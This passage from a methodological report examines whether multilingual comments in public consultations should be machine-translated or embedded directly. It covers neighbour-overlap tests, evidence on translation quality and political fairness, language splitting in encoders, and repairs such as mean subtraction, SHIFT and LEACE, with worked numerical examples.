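An ordinary significance test assumes that translation makes no difference. With too little data it will not detect one, and a careless reader may take that as proof that translation is safe. A non-inferiority test avoids this problem by assuming that the damage exceeds the threshold, so too little data leads to an inconclusive result instead of a pass.

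Translation preserved similarity in ten languages and caused detectable distortion in four. The evidence for the others was inconclusive. These results are among the most relevant for organisers considering translating first, because the texts are political and the test concerns similarity itself. They also show that a good result in one language may not hold for another.

Passing this test has a limited meaning, though. The threshold depends on the encoders, which may disagree a lot in a language they represent badly, making the test easier to pass. A pass is also weak evidence that the embeddings capture stance. If an encoder places "free buses" next to "never free buses" in both Portuguese and English, translation has preserved the similarity, even though it is a mistake. Manifestos are also edited prose, while residents' comments contain slang and spelling mistakes and are shorter, which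 gives translators less context.

### Neighbour overlap

An average over half a million pairs can look stable even when each text's closest companions change. Those companions are important because algorithms such as UMAP start from them. Neighbour overlap measures the change directly, as the share of nearest texts that stay the same when a text is translated or reworded:

overlap = |N(x) ∩ N(x′)| / k

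Here N(x) is the set of the k texts nearest to the original, and N(x′) is the set of the k texts nearest to its translation. Suppose the five comments nearest to a French complaint about late buses are numbers 12, 31, 40, 58 and 77, and the five nearest to its English translation are 12, 40, 58, 63 and 90. The two sets share three comments, so the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6.

Kimura-Ida (2026), in *Cross-lingual Comparison of Research Funding Projects with Multilingual Sentence-BERT*, applied the measure to projects funded by KAKENHI, a large Japanese grant programme whose project descriptions are mostly in Japanese. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the titles and abstracts into English, and a small multilingual encoder embedded both versions. Kimura-Ida then found each version's ten nearest neighbours among about 328,000 projects from British and American funders. Across 1,000 randomly chosen projects,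 the Japanese text and its translation shared an average of only 2.9 of their ten neighbours. The average was 2.2 for another 1,000 projects, whose researchers had supplied their own English descriptions.

The distances help explain these low numbers. For embeddings of length 1, a distance d corresponds to a cosine similarity of 1 − d²/2.

| Comparison | Average distance | Corresponding cosine similarity |
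|---|---|---|
| Japanese text and its machine translation | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Japanese text and the researchers' own English | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Japanese text and neighbouring English-language projects | 0.76 | 0.71 |

The encoder placed a project only somewhat closer to its own translation than to projects by other people in other countries. Because this gap is so narrow, a small shift is enough to give the project new neighbours.

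An overlap of 2.9 is still far more than chance, which would give almost none in a collection of this size. The collection is also so crowded that many projects are nearly tied for tenth-nearest neighbour. A consultation with 1,000 comments has fewer near-ties, so its overlap could well be higher. A comment can also change neighbours without changing clusters. For example, a comment about late buses could exchange all ten neighbours for ten other comments about late buses and stay in the same cluster.

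The study lacks a same-language paraphrase as a baseline, and this is its main gap because the result doesn't show whether the change came mostly from crossing languages or from rewording in general. If someone had reworded the Japanese descriptions in Japanese and the rewordings had shared nine neighbours with the originals, crossing languages would be responsible for most of the change. If they had shared only three, the encoder would be sensitive to any rewording, and translation would explain little of the change.

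The difference between 2.9 and 2.2 is also hard to interpret because the figures come from different sets of projects, and researchers who describe their work in English may add or omit things for foreign readers. Kimura-Ida suggests that the model's translations may stay closer to the Japanese than the researchers' own, but only within this embedding space, and does not conclude that they are better.

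Other researchers have used baselines that an organiser could adapt. *Machine Translation for Accessible Multi-Language Text Analysis* (2023) describes translating tweets into English and back, then comparing the distance between the two versions with the distances between different tweets. This standard is lenient, since a translated tweet can lose much of its meaning and still be closer to the original than an unrelated tweet is. *PaliBench* (2026), which covers texts in the classical Indian language Pali, uses a stricter standard. It measures how far three human translations typically are from their average, then divides a machine translation's distance from that average by this amount. A score below 1 means that the machine translation differs from the average less than the human translations typically do.

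The organisers of a consultation could ask French speakers to reword 50 French comments without changing their meaning. Suppose that each original shares six of its ten nearest neighbours with its rewording and five with its translation. Translation then changes about one more neighbour in ten than ordinary rewording does, which would affect few clusters. If the figures were nine and five, the organisers should find out what the translator is changing in the comments.

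### Where translation has worked well

The best case for translating comes from moral language on social media, which seems likely to suffer in translation. In *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, Skórski (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to translate 51,744 English posts from Reddit and Twitter into Polish. Human annotators had already labelled the posts for five kinds of moral concern, such as care and fairness. The translation cost about 200 dollars, or less than half a cent per post, so price is no longer much of a reason for a city to avoid it.

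Skórski embedded both versions and trained simple classifiers to recognise each moral concern. The scores below are AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random post with the label above a random one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Moral concern | Reddit, English | Reddit, Polish | Twitter, English | Twitter, Polish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.850 | 0.843 | 0.845 | 0.835 |
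| Fairness | 0.776 | 0.771 | 0.843 | 0.830 |
| Loyalty | 0.785 | 0.775 | 0.806 | 0.792 |
| Authority | 0.801 | 0.785 | 0.837 | 0.818 |
| Sanctity | 0.766 | 0.765 | 0.813 | 0.802 |

The losses are small. If the same holds for residents' comments, translation should usually preserve the difference between someone who wants free buses because fares are unfair and someone who worries about isolated pensioners.

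Authority lost the most. Skórski attributes this to real differences in how Polish speakers express authority, but the labels come from annotators who read the English posts, and no Polish speaker labelled the translations, so weak translation could also explain the loss. Manual review also found changes of register. In one post the writer asks whether it was wrong to have slept with someone, and the Polish uses a much coarser verb. A language model audited about 200 posts from each of ten collections and found errors in 1.5% of them, counting reversed meanings as errors. At that rate, a city that translated 300 comments would have four or five with errors. That is too few to change the main finding, but an error would matter if the city quoted that comment.

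The English posts and their Polish translations had an average cosine similarity of 0.89, compared with about 0.30 for random pairs. This is weaker evidence than the classifiers provide, because texts with opposite meanings can also score high. Blair and colleagues' reversed opinion scored 0.87, though with a different encoder. *Detecting Fine-Grained Cross-Lingual Semantic Divergences without Supervision by Learning to Rank* (2020) reported that LASER, an early multilingual encoder, missed many differences in meaning between supposedly matching sentences. *BETA-Labeling for Multilingual Dataset Construction in Low-Resource IR* (2026) reported that the problem remains. Its similarity scores often looked acceptable after translation even when implicit meaning had deteriorated, especially when the source language had little training data.

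English and Polish speakers also share much of their political culture, at least online. Kabir, Ahmed and colleagues found in *Semantic Label Drift in Cross-Cultural Translation* that machine translation, including by modern language models, can change a text's correct label, and they link this to cultural distance between the languages. This is compatible with Skórski's finding, because translation may do little harm between culturally close languages and more between distant ones, such as English and Bengali.

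Earlier political science research on translation was mostly encouraging. *Solving Classification Tasks with Large Language Models for Comparative Research* (2023) used English as a bridge for sorting Hungarian and Polish bills into policy areas. Licht, Sczepanski and colleagues (2024), in *No More Cost in Translation*, found only minor differences between free and commercial translation systems for text analysis. Osorio, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil is in the Details*, reported that a model for texts about armed conflict even did better on machine-translated articles, despite measurable distortions. However, Hauke Licht had argued for multilingual sentence embeddings as an alternative to translation. He compared them with word counts from translated manifestos, a method that modern encoders have replaced, so his comparison doesn't settle which approach is better today.

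Most of these researchers were classifying texts, and classifiers tolerate translation errors better than clustering algorithms do. If a translator always turns courteous Portuguese requests into questions, a classifier trained on correctly labeled translations can learn that such questions express support. A clustering algorithm has no labels to learn from, so it may group the questions together because of their form.

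### Whose words are translated worse

A small average loss can still fall mainly on one group. In *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, Lerner and Yvon (2025) looked for such differences in European Parliament speeches, which have professional translations in many languages. They aligned the speeches sentence by sentence across 21 languages and recorded each speaker's party. Five language models then translated 23,386 sentences from 2011 in all 420 directions between these languages.

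They scored each translation by two measures. One, sBLEU, counts the words and phrases that it shares with the professional version, while COMET uses a trained model to judge quality. Scores for different language pairs aren't comparable, because 30 may be good for Finnish and poor for Spanish. Lerner and Yvon therefore ranked the parliament's eight political groups within each language pair, giving 0 points to the group with the worst translations and 7 to the group with the best. The average of these points over all the pairs is called a Borda count. A model that treated all groups alike would give each about 3.5. These are the results for the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B:

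| Political group, roughly from left to right | By sBLEU | By COMET |
|---|---|---|
| European United Left/Nordic Green Left | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 5.08 | 5.47 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 3.81 | 1.06 |
| Liberals and Democrats | 4.73 | 5.16 |
| European People's Party | 4.65 | 5.81 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 3.33 | 4.32 |
| Europe of Freedom and Democracy | 3.33 | 3.44 |
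| Members outside any group | 2.00 | 2.40 |

The large centre-left, liberal and centre-right groups got the best translations, and the radical left and the unaffiliated members got some of the worst. All five models showed much the same pattern. Part of this pattern depends on the measure used, since the Greens are slightly above 3.5 by one measure and near the bottom by the other.

A Borda count ranks political groups but does not show how far apart they are, as Lerner and Yvon acknowledge. The underlying sBLEU scores suggest that the differences are modest. For translation into English, the scores range from 39.8 out of 100 for the radical left to 41.6 for the Socialists and Democrats. The differences between source languages are much larger. The same model scored 48.7 translating into English from Spanish and 33.2 from Lithuanian, for sentences with the same content. In a European consultation,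 a resident's language would probably affect translation quality far more than their politics.

Lerner and Yvon also checked whether some parties talk about subjects that are harder to translate. They used parliamentary committees as a stand-in for subjects and found that the subject mattered, but party had its own effect in most language pairs. They suspect that the models' training data causes this effect. Outsiders may also use fewer stock phrases, so two good translations of their speeches would share fewer words. Ruling this out would require human judges to rate the translations, which the study did not include. The models are small and old by current standards, but the pattern was almost identical in the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama, so there is no reason to assume that larger models remove it.

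The paper calls for "extreme caution" about automatic translation in multilingual deliberation, with the Conference on the Future of Europe as its example. It didn't cluster the translations, but translation errors could affect that step. If a small group's comments come out slightly garbled, they may scatter, and an algorithm like HDBSCAN will leave isolated points out of every cluster. The report would then omit the group's view even though nobody had misclassified it.

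### Choosing between the two routes

This evidence doesn't show that either route is better for every consultation. The manifesto study supports translation in ten languages, while direct embedding suits organisers who don't trust the translator and have an encoder that handles the language well. Both are cheap, so a team can run both and compare them on the comment pairs it wrote down beforehand. Translating one set of pairs into the other languages would be a poor shortcut, because *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) found that translated items were a doubtful substitute for native writing in Hausa and Yoruba.

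Suppose the city tries 30 pairs that include a French comment and 30 that include a Portuguese one, with these results:

| Pairs grouped correctly | Translated into English | Originals |
|---|---|---|
| French | 27 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Portuguese | 28 of 30 | 21 of 30 |

Translation is the better choice here, mostly because of the Portuguese comments. The combined scores alone, 55 against 47, would not have shown that the encoder performs poorly in only one language. The team should still read the five pairs that translation got wrong. If they all involve polite requests, a better instruction to the translator may fix the problem.

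The two runs also show which comments to check by hand first. If 40 of the 300 French and Portuguese comments change groups depending on the route, a bilingual reader can start with those. The reader should also check a random sample of the other 260, because the same "never" may be lost in both routes.

Machine translation and direct embedding may both be inadequate for languages with very few speakers. *Do Rule-Based Tools Help LLMs Translate Endangered Uralic Languages in the Prompt* (2026) includes tests on Moksha, a language of central Russia. The language model produced one acceptable translation with a plain prompt and eleven with help from rule-based language tools. A sentence about a man's trembling chin became "The sun is setting", and even with the tools' help "Father began to laugh" became "Father was silent". Both outputs are fluent English, so an encoder would embed them with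 no sign that they are wrong. An encoder trained on little Moksha is unlikely to do better with the originals. When a few dozen comments arrive in such a language, the organisers should pay a speaker to translate them.

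## Testing whether comments group by language instead of meaning

Organisers who embed the original comments avoid translation errors but risk language splitting, where two comments end up close together just because both are in French. Organisers can test an encoder for this fault before they use it. There are several fixes, but the simplest can also remove a real difference of opinion between language groups.

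### Meaning plus a language offset

A simple model of the language identity signal treats an embedding as a sum:

embedding = meaning + language offset

Every text in a language gets the same offset. Suppose that "buses should be free" has the meaning (1, 0) and "fares should be lower" has the meaning (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.6. English and Portuguese each add an offset of length 1, perpendicular to both meanings and to the other language's offset, so each embedding needs four numbers:

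| Comment | Embedding |
|---|---|
| "Buses should be free" in English | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| "Buses should be free" in Portuguese | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| "Fares should be lower" in English | (0.6, 0.8, 1, 0) |

Each embedding has length √2, so the product of the two lengths is 2. The translation pair scores 1 / 2 = 0.5. The two English comments, which express different opinions, score (0.6 + 1) / 2 = 0.8. A clustering algorithm would therefore tend to group the English comments together and leave the Portuguese one out.

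Whether this happens depends on the length of the offsets and how similar the opinions are. With offsets of length c, and two opinions whose meanings have a similarity of s, a translation pair scores 1 / (1 + c²) and the two opinions in one language score (s + c²) / (1 + c²). The same-language pair therefore scores higher when c² is greater than 1 − s. That requires an offset longer than about 0.63 when s = 0.6, but only about 0.32 when s = 0.9. Many comments in a consultation have similar meanings because most people write about the same few proposals. An encoder that works well for web search, where texts cover many subjects, may therefore split a consultation by language.

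Real embeddings don't follow this sum exactly, but they clearly show the same pattern. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) embedded German and French summaries of the same Swiss court cases. The embeddings varied most along a direction that separated the two languages almost exactly. Fan and colleagues attribute such separation partly to training. Developers often fill each batch with texts from a single source, so an encoder is rarely trained to compare texts from different sources. Training on large amounts of text in one language at a time also pushes the languages apart, even when the training data includes translations.

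### Three tests

The quickest test is to predict the language from the embedding. An analyst takes equal numbers of French and Portuguese texts, trains a simple linear classifier on two-thirds of their embeddings, and checks how often it identifies the language of the rest. Accuracy of about 50% means the classifier has found no language signal. The texts should be translations of one another, because if French speakers mostly wrote about trams and Portuguese speakers about buses, the classifier could identify the language from the subject.

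High accuracy shows that the embeddings contain a language signal, but that signal may be harmless. In the model above, offsets of length 0.3 would let a classifier identify every language correctly. The translation pair would still score higher than the two English opinions, at 0.92 compared with 0.63, as it should.

A more direct test compares each comment with its translation and with a distractor, a text in the comment's own language that has a different meaning. The analyst checks which of the two has an embedding closer to the comment's, and reports how often it is the distractor. Random distractors make this test too easy for a consultation. A better distractor for "buses should be free" is a comment in the same language that opposes free buses, because the software will have to separate such pairs.

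The remaining test compares an encoder's results on a mixed-language pool, which resembles a multilingual consultation, with its results on each language alone. An encoder might find the right answer every time when all the candidates are in Portuguese, then fail when French and English candidates are added.

*LAReQA* (Roy, Constant and colleagues, 2020) describes this difference as weak versus strong alignment. An encoder has weak alignment if, for any text, the nearest text in another language is the right match. It has strong alignment if all the right matches are closer than all the wrong ones, whatever their language. The encoder in the worked example has only weak alignment. The English comment on free buses is closer to its Portuguese translation (0.5) than to the Portuguese comment on lower fares (0.3), but it is closer still to the English comment on lower fares.

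To test for strong alignment, Roy and colleagues took questions in 11 languages, each with a correct answer in every language, and pooled all the candidate answers. They trained several versions of multilingual BERT on the same question-and-answer data, changing only the languages and how they filled the batches. The scores below are mean average precision, which is 1 when all the correct answers come first. The last column gives the accuracy of a classifier at telling English from Chinese.

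| Training pairs | Mixed pool | One-language pool | Language predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 0.29 | 0.80 | 97.7% |
| Question and answer in one language, batches mix languages | 0.23 | 0.85 | 99.2% |
| Question and answer in one language, each batch in one language | 0.52 | 0.86 | 87.5% |
| Question and answer may be in different languages | 0.66 | 0.79 | 54.0% |

The mixed pool has 11 correct answers to rank, which makes its difficulty different from the other pool's, so it is better to compare models within a column than scores across columns. The model in the second row is among the best when all candidates share a language but the worst when they don't. In its training, the right answer was always in the question's language and many of the wrong ones weren't, so it could find the right answer partly by matching languages. Using only one language in each training batch removed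 this shortcut and more than doubled the mixed-pool score.

The strongly aligned model in the last row did best on the mixed pool but worst within a single language. Translating everything into English before searching beat every multilingual model on the mixed pool, with a score of 0.72. These models are old, so the results are little help in deciding whether translation or a multilingual model is better now, but they show why a team should not choose an encoder by its scores in separate languages.

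Reimers and Gurevych (2020), in *Making Monolingual Sentence Embeddings Multilingual using Knowledge Distillation*, tested encoders on pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. They tested the encoders on each of ten language combinations separately, then on all the pairs together. An encoder without a bias towards some combinations should score about the same on the combined set as it does on average across the ten.

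| Encoder | Average of separate lists | Joint list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | 74.4 | 73.1 | −1.29 |
| LASER | 69.5 | 68.6 | −0.92 |
| mUSE | 81.7 | 81.6 | −0.19 |
| Student copying an English encoder | 84.0 | 83.9 | −0.11 |

The first two differences are statistically significant and the last two are not. The student's small loss makes sense because learning to copy an English encoder pulls translations together. LaBSE's result is more surprising, because it lost little more than a point even though a two-dimensional plot of its embeddings shows English and Russian as drastically separate regions. Such a plot is a good reason to run the other tests, but it doesn't measure how much harm the separation does. The joint list is also a fairly gentle test, since it ranks pairs and never directly compares a translation with a distractor for the same sentence.

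### Newer models and the same fault

Six years later, results depend heavily on the model. *Steering beyond Language* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran the distractor test on LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 language model, with 1,500 sentences in 18 languages. In 36.2% of comparisons, a sentence in the same language with a different meaning was closer to the original than its translation was. On average, a translation was 86% as far from the original as an unrelated sentence in the original's language.

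That figure probably overstates the problem for consultations. Lin and colleagues used a model that had not been trained to place translations together, and they did not train it further. They took its internal state after a prompt to sum up the sentence in one word. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs? (2026)* describes a similar comparison on European Parliament sentences with another general language model, Llama 3.2 1B. Portuguese, Spanish and French all formed well-defined clusters, but the Portuguese and Spanish clusters were much closer to each other than to the French one. A city's encoder could therefore handle one pair of languages well and split another, so the city should report the test results for each pair separately.

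Some encoders built for search still show a strong language bias, even though they are trained on similarity. In *LANGSAE EDITING*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) used the encoder multilingual-e5-large to search a pool of passages with 900 Chinese questions. Every passage existed in the same ten languages, so each language made up 10% of the pool. Of the incorrect passages in the top 20 results, 97.7% were in Chinese, compared with the 10% expected from an encoder with no language bias.

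In *SHIFT*, Jang, Hong and colleagues (2026) compared six encoders by the share of relevant texts in other languages that appeared in the top 20 results. On a set of European Parliament speeches, multilingual-e5-large retrieved only 9.5% of the relevant speeches in other languages for English queries, although it retrieved 30.2% of relevant speeches overall. The encoder bge-m3 retrieved 29.3% of the relevant speeches in other languages. Parliamentary speeches are about as close as these benchmarks get to public comments, so a team choosing between the two encoders has good reason to start with bge-m3.

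Testing only with English queries can also hide the fault. On one set of passages, gte-Qwen2-1.5B-instruct found 89% of the relevant texts in other languages when the question was in English, but 63% when it was in Vietnamese. To treat all languages alike, Yang, Jiang and Baldwin (2025), in *Language Bias in Information Retrieval*, suggest running the same query in each language and checking whether the results come back in the same order. In their test with European Parliament speeches and 24 languages, the top five results agreed only weakly across languages, and searches in Maltese and Irish were less accurate than those in widely spoken languages. The test used old encoders, but it is easy to repeat with new ones.

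Bias can also enter after the embedding step. Many search systems use a reranker, a second model that reads the query together with each candidate text and reorders the candidates. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *All Languages Matter*, tested rerankers on questions in 13 languages. With a widely used reranker from the BGE family, most of the top five passages were in English or the question's own language. The paper gives their share as "more than 70%" in one place and "around 60%" in another.

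Some of that concentration may be justified, because the passages came from Wikipedia, whose English edition is the largest, and the questions were originally in English. To check, Wang and colleagues generated an answer from each language's passages separately and kept the best one. The best answers came from many languages, and the average score rose from 48.9 to 63.6 with one of the answering models. Keeping the best of several attempts would raise the score even if the reranker had no bias, so the increase overstates how much a fairer reranker could help. When software retrieves comments to illustrate a theme, a reranker could fill the list with English comments even if the comments were clustered correctly.

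*Trilingual Topic Modeling of Sri Lankan Parliamentary Debates* (Dhanapala, Daishika and colleagues, 2026) reports a better outcome with real political speech. The study embedded 19,553 speeches in Sinhala, Tamil and English with bge-m3, then applied UMAP and HDBSCAN, which is nearly the pipeline a consultation would use. An older method based on word counts had split topics by language. With embeddings, most of the 30 broad topics contained speeches in more than one language, and their sizes over time tracked events such as the 2022 economic crisis.

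This is encouraging but weak evidence that the encoder treats the languages alike. Of 300 sampled speeches that the researchers labelled by topic, 273 were in Sinhala, 19 in Tamil and 8 in English. A topic can count as mixed if it has hundreds of Sinhala speeches and a few in Tamil, even if most Tamil speeches on that subject are in other topics.

Two of the study's averages also suggest that language still mattered a good deal. With bge-m3, speeches on the same topic in different languages had an average similarity of 0.52, while all pairs of speeches in the sample averaged 0.55. More than four-fifths of those pairs consist of two Sinhala speeches, mostly on different topics, so sharing a language seems to have counted for at least as much as sharing a topic. The comparison is rough because there are so few speeches in Tamil and English, but the other three encoders in the study show the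 same pattern. Similarity scores can also mislead without a baseline. With multilingual-e5-large, same-topic speeches in different languages scored 0.83, which is high on its own but below the encoder's average of 0.91 for all pairs.

### Subtracting each language's mean

The simplest repair follows directly from the model:

1. Sort the comments by language.
2. Average the embeddings in each language.
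3. Subtract that average from every embedding in the language.

If m is the meaning of a comment, o the offset of its language and m̄ the average meaning of all comments in that language, the result is

(m + o) − (m̄ + o) = m − m̄

Subtracting each language's average removes the offset, but it also removes the average meaning of the comments in that language. This does no harm if the language groups hold the same mix of opinions. Suppose half the comments in each language support free buses and half support lower fares. The average meaning is then (0.8, 0.4) in both languages. Subtracting it leaves (0.2, −0.4) for every comment on free buses and (−0.2, 0.4) for every comment on fares, so translations match exactly.

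However, language groups in a consultation often disagree, and that may be the most important thing for the organisers to learn. Suppose 80% of 100 French speakers and 20% of 100 Portuguese speakers support free buses, and the rest oppose them. If each opinion is a single number, +1 for support and −1 for opposition, the French mean is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the Portuguese mean is −0.6. These figures leave out the offsets, which the subtraction removes anyway.

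| Resident | Before | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| French-speaking supporter | 1 | 0.4 |
| French-speaking opponent | −1 | −1.6 |
| Portuguese-speaking supporter | 1 | 1.6 |
| Portuguese-speaking opponent | −1 | −0.4 |

Before the repair, supporters in both languages were at the same point. Afterwards, a French-speaking supporter (0.4) is 0.8 away from a Portuguese-speaking opponent (−0.4) and 1.2 away from a Portuguese-speaking supporter (1.6). An algorithm that joins the closest points first, as HDBSCAN does, would tend to put the 80 French-speaking supporters with the 80 Portuguese-speaking opponents. Both language groups now average zero, so the repair has erased a real difference between them. It would replace language splitting with false merging, but the map would look better because the languages overlap.

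Some search benchmarks can't show whether mean subtraction removes real differences in opinion between language groups. Belebele and XQuAD, which researchers have used to test the repairs described below, contain the same passages in every language, so the average meaning is the same in each and subtracting it does no harm. A good score on such a benchmark is therefore little reassurance for a consultation in which opinion differs between language groups.

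### Estimating the offset from translations

Jang and colleagues' method, SHIFT, avoids most of the problem by measuring the offset on other texts. They take pairs made up of a text and its translation, embed both, and subtract one embedding from the other. Both have the same meaning, so it cancels out:

(m + o₂) − (m + o₁) = o₂ − o₁

Averaging this difference over many translation pairs gives a vector for each language, which the software subtracts from every document in that language. In the bus example, suppose Portuguese adds 0.3 to every score and French adds nothing, so Portuguese-speaking supporters score 1.3 and opponents score −0.7. The average difference between translations is then 0.3, and subtracting it returns the scores to 1 and −1, regardless of how many Portuguese speakers support the proposal.

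Jang and colleagues compared this with mean subtraction and with a method that removes each language's main direction. They calculated all three corrections from the same translated web passages, so their mean subtraction did not use the averages of the texts they were searching. For English queries on four benchmarks, the table gives the average share of relevant texts in other languages that ranked in the top 20 results.

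| Encoder | No repair | Language mean subtracted | Main direction removed | SHIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large | 54.0% | 66.0% | 67.7% | 69.4% |
| embeddinggemma-300m | 72.8% | 74.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% |
| bge-m3 | 68.4% | 67.3% | 68.2% | 68.9% |

The encoder with the strongest bias gained 12 to 15 points, whichever repair was used. The other two gained little, and two of the repairs slightly harmed bge-m3. Jang and colleagues suggest that when languages are already well aligned, removing a component shared across a whole language can also remove meaning. A team that starts with a well-aligned encoder may do best not to apply a repair.

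SHIFT can also overcorrect. Multilingual-e5-large did best when the software subtracted only 60% of the vector, while the other five encoders did best with all of it. As the researchers increased the correction for Chinese alone, searches found more relevant Chinese passages, but eventually these displaced relevant passages in other languages. A city that adjusted the correction until its smallest language group looked well served could make searches worse for the other groups.

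The method could cause problems in consultations because its vectors come from machine-translated web passages, so they may include translation artefacts that residents' own writing lacks. Human translations of a few hundred real comments would match that writing more closely, though a smaller sample gives a less stable average. The method also requires each comment's language to be identified, and it has no obvious correction for a sentence that is half French and half Portuguese.

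Mean subtraction differs from the similarly named correction in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (Ren, Sun and Liang, 2026), which removes a single average that is nearly the same for all languages. That correction makes unrelated texts look less alike, but it can't remove a difference between French and Portuguese. It slightly but consistently improved the sorting of texts into categories across 38 encoders, many of them chosen because they had a large shared average. Whitening, a more drastic correction that rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction, made all five encoders that Ren and colleagues tested worse.

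### Removing a language subspace

Another group of repairs looks for the directions in which languages differ and flattens the embeddings along them. Lin and colleagues find these directions from translations. The worked example shows the steps:

1. Take the English and Portuguese versions of "buses should be free", (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1).
2. Average them, which gives (1, 0, 0.5, 0.5).
3. Subtract the average from each version. The remainders, (0, 0, 0.5, −0.5) and (0, 0, −0.5, 0.5), contain no meaning, only language.
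4. Repeat this for many sentences and find the few directions that account for most of the remainders. In this case there is only one.
5. Remove from every embedding the part that lies along those directions.

Both versions of "buses should be free" become (1, 0, 0.5, 0.5), so their similarity rises from 0.5 to 1. The English comment on lower fares becomes (0.6, 0.8, 0.5, 0.5), and its similarity to both is 1.1 / 1.5, or about 0.73, so each version is now closer to its translation than to the comment on lower fares. Lin and colleagues likewise remove one direction fewer than the number of languages, a setting they chose because it gave the best results in their tests.

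They make the correction at each of the language model's later layers. The scores below are for LLaMA-2-7B. Matching means finding a sentence's translation among sentences in the other language, between English and about 200 other languages. The last column gives scores on a broad set of tests in English.

| How the directions were found | Matching translations | English tests |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 25.4 | 46.8 |
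| Random directions | 24.9 | 46.8 |
| Differences between language averages | 40.9 | 50.0 |
| Remainders from wrongly paired sentences | 44.3 | 52.3 |
| Remainders from correct translations | 49.4 | 54.6 |

Correct translations gave the best results. This supports estimating a correction from matched texts, since any difference between unmatched texts can end up in the correction. However, the matching task has candidates in only one language at a time, so it measures weak alignment and provides little evidence about whether a wrong candidate in the same language as the query would still rank above the correct translation. Removing too many directions also lowered the score on the English tests. With translations in 15 languages, removing about 14 directions worked best, and Lin and colleagues suspect that the directions beyond those carry meaning.

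Fan and colleagues use LEACE, which needs only a language label for each text. It changes the embeddings as little as possible while ensuring that no linear classifier can predict the language better than by always guessing the most common one. In a multilingual document search, this raised the share of searches whose first result was correct from 18% to 83%. The search tested strong alignment because all the candidates were in one mixed-language pool.

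They also tested clustering, which makes their study the most relevant one here, but they removed information about each text's source, not its language. They mixed newspaper articles, summaries of congressional bills and presidential orders, then sorted them into 21 clusters with k-means. They measured purity, the share of texts that belong to the most common topic in their cluster. Removing source information raised purity from 0.33 to 0.48 for one encoder and improved it for all ten. The same method may well help with clusters of multilingual comments, since the calculation treats a language label the same way as a source label. But they didn't test whether opposing views within a topic stayed separate.

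Like mean subtraction, LEACE can remove real differences of opinion between language groups. It makes the average embedding equal in all languages, and Fan and colleagues warn that it can distort content correlated with the label it removes. In the one-number example, where French speakers average 0.6 and Portuguese speakers −0.6, the only linear way to make the averages equal is to multiply every opinion by zero, which would put supporters and opponents at the same point. Real embeddings have hundreds of other directions, so the loss would be smaller, but it would affect exactly the opinions that divide the language groups. Fitting LEACE to translations of the same comments before applying it to the consultation should avoid most of this loss.

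### Editing with a sparse autoencoder

Kim and colleagues' repair is more selective. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites an embedding as a long list of features, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the embedding from that list. Theirs turns 1,024 numbers into 262,144 features, of which at most 4,096 are active for any text. The repair has four steps:

1. Train the autoencoder to rebuild embeddings as accurately as possible.
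2. Count how often each feature is active in each language.
3. For each language, mark the features that are active in at least 99.9% of its texts, together with those that reach this level in several languages.
4. Set the marked features to zero and rebuild the embedding.

A feature that is active in nearly every Chinese text, whatever the subject, probably reflects the language more than any particular meaning. Rebuilding the embeddings without removing any features barely changed the results, so the gains came from removing them.

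With multilingual-e5-large, the share of matching passages in the top 20 rose from 50% to 63% on one benchmark and from 78% to 92% on another. For Chinese questions, Chinese passages fell from 97.7% of the wrong results to 40.4%, which is still four times their share of the pool. Russian questions on the first benchmark hardly improved. With another encoder, jina-embeddings-v3, the averages rose by only 0.3 and 1.5 percentage points, which fits the pattern of large gains for strongly biased encoders and small gains for the rest.

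The results are sensitive to the threshold in the third step. On the first benchmark, lowering it from 99.9% to 99.7% reduced the share of matching passages found to 46%, which is worse than with no repair. At 99.5%, the share was 9%. Removing only the features specific to one language also did slightly worse than no repair, so the method depends on removing some features that several languages share. It is hard to rule out that these shared features carry meaning a consultation would need.

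Kim and colleagues also trained the autoencoder only on texts of at least 250 tokens, or very roughly 200 English words, while a Polis statement has at most 140 characters. The autoencoder might rebuild such short texts less accurately, and features that are always active in long passages may not be active in short ones. A city would have to test the autoencoder on real comments, and would gain little from using it if an encoder such as bge-m3 already passed.

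### Testing a repair on real comments

No published study tests any of these repairs on a multilingual consultation in which opinions differ between the language groups, so organisers need to run their own test. They could start with 50 comments in each language, pairing each comment with a human translation and an opposing comment in the same language. Suppose the encoder places comments closer to their translations than to the opposing comments in 47 of 50 cases for French, but in only 31 of 50 for Portuguese. The encoder then has a problem with Portuguese that the 78% average across both languages would partly hide. The organisers could try another encoder first, and a repair estimated from translations only if that fails.

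Passing the distractor test is not enough to show that a repair works, because the test checks mainly whether translations are close together and barely measures differences between the groups. Bilingual readers could label the stance of 100 original comments in each language. For each French comment that expresses support, the analyst then finds the five nearest Portuguese comments and counts how many also express support, before and after the repair. If the share falls from 70% to 40%, the repair is grouping people who disagree, as mean subtraction did in the bus example. The analyst should also compare, before and after the repair, the pairs of comments that the organisers earlier agreed must stay apart.

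The labels also give a measure of support in each language group that doesn't depend on any embedding. If readers find 80% support among French speakers and 20% among Portuguese speakers, the final clusters should show a gap of about that size. If the gap has disappeared, the organisers should reject the repair, even if its map shows the two languages perfectly mixed.

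## Testing whether culturally specific meanings survive

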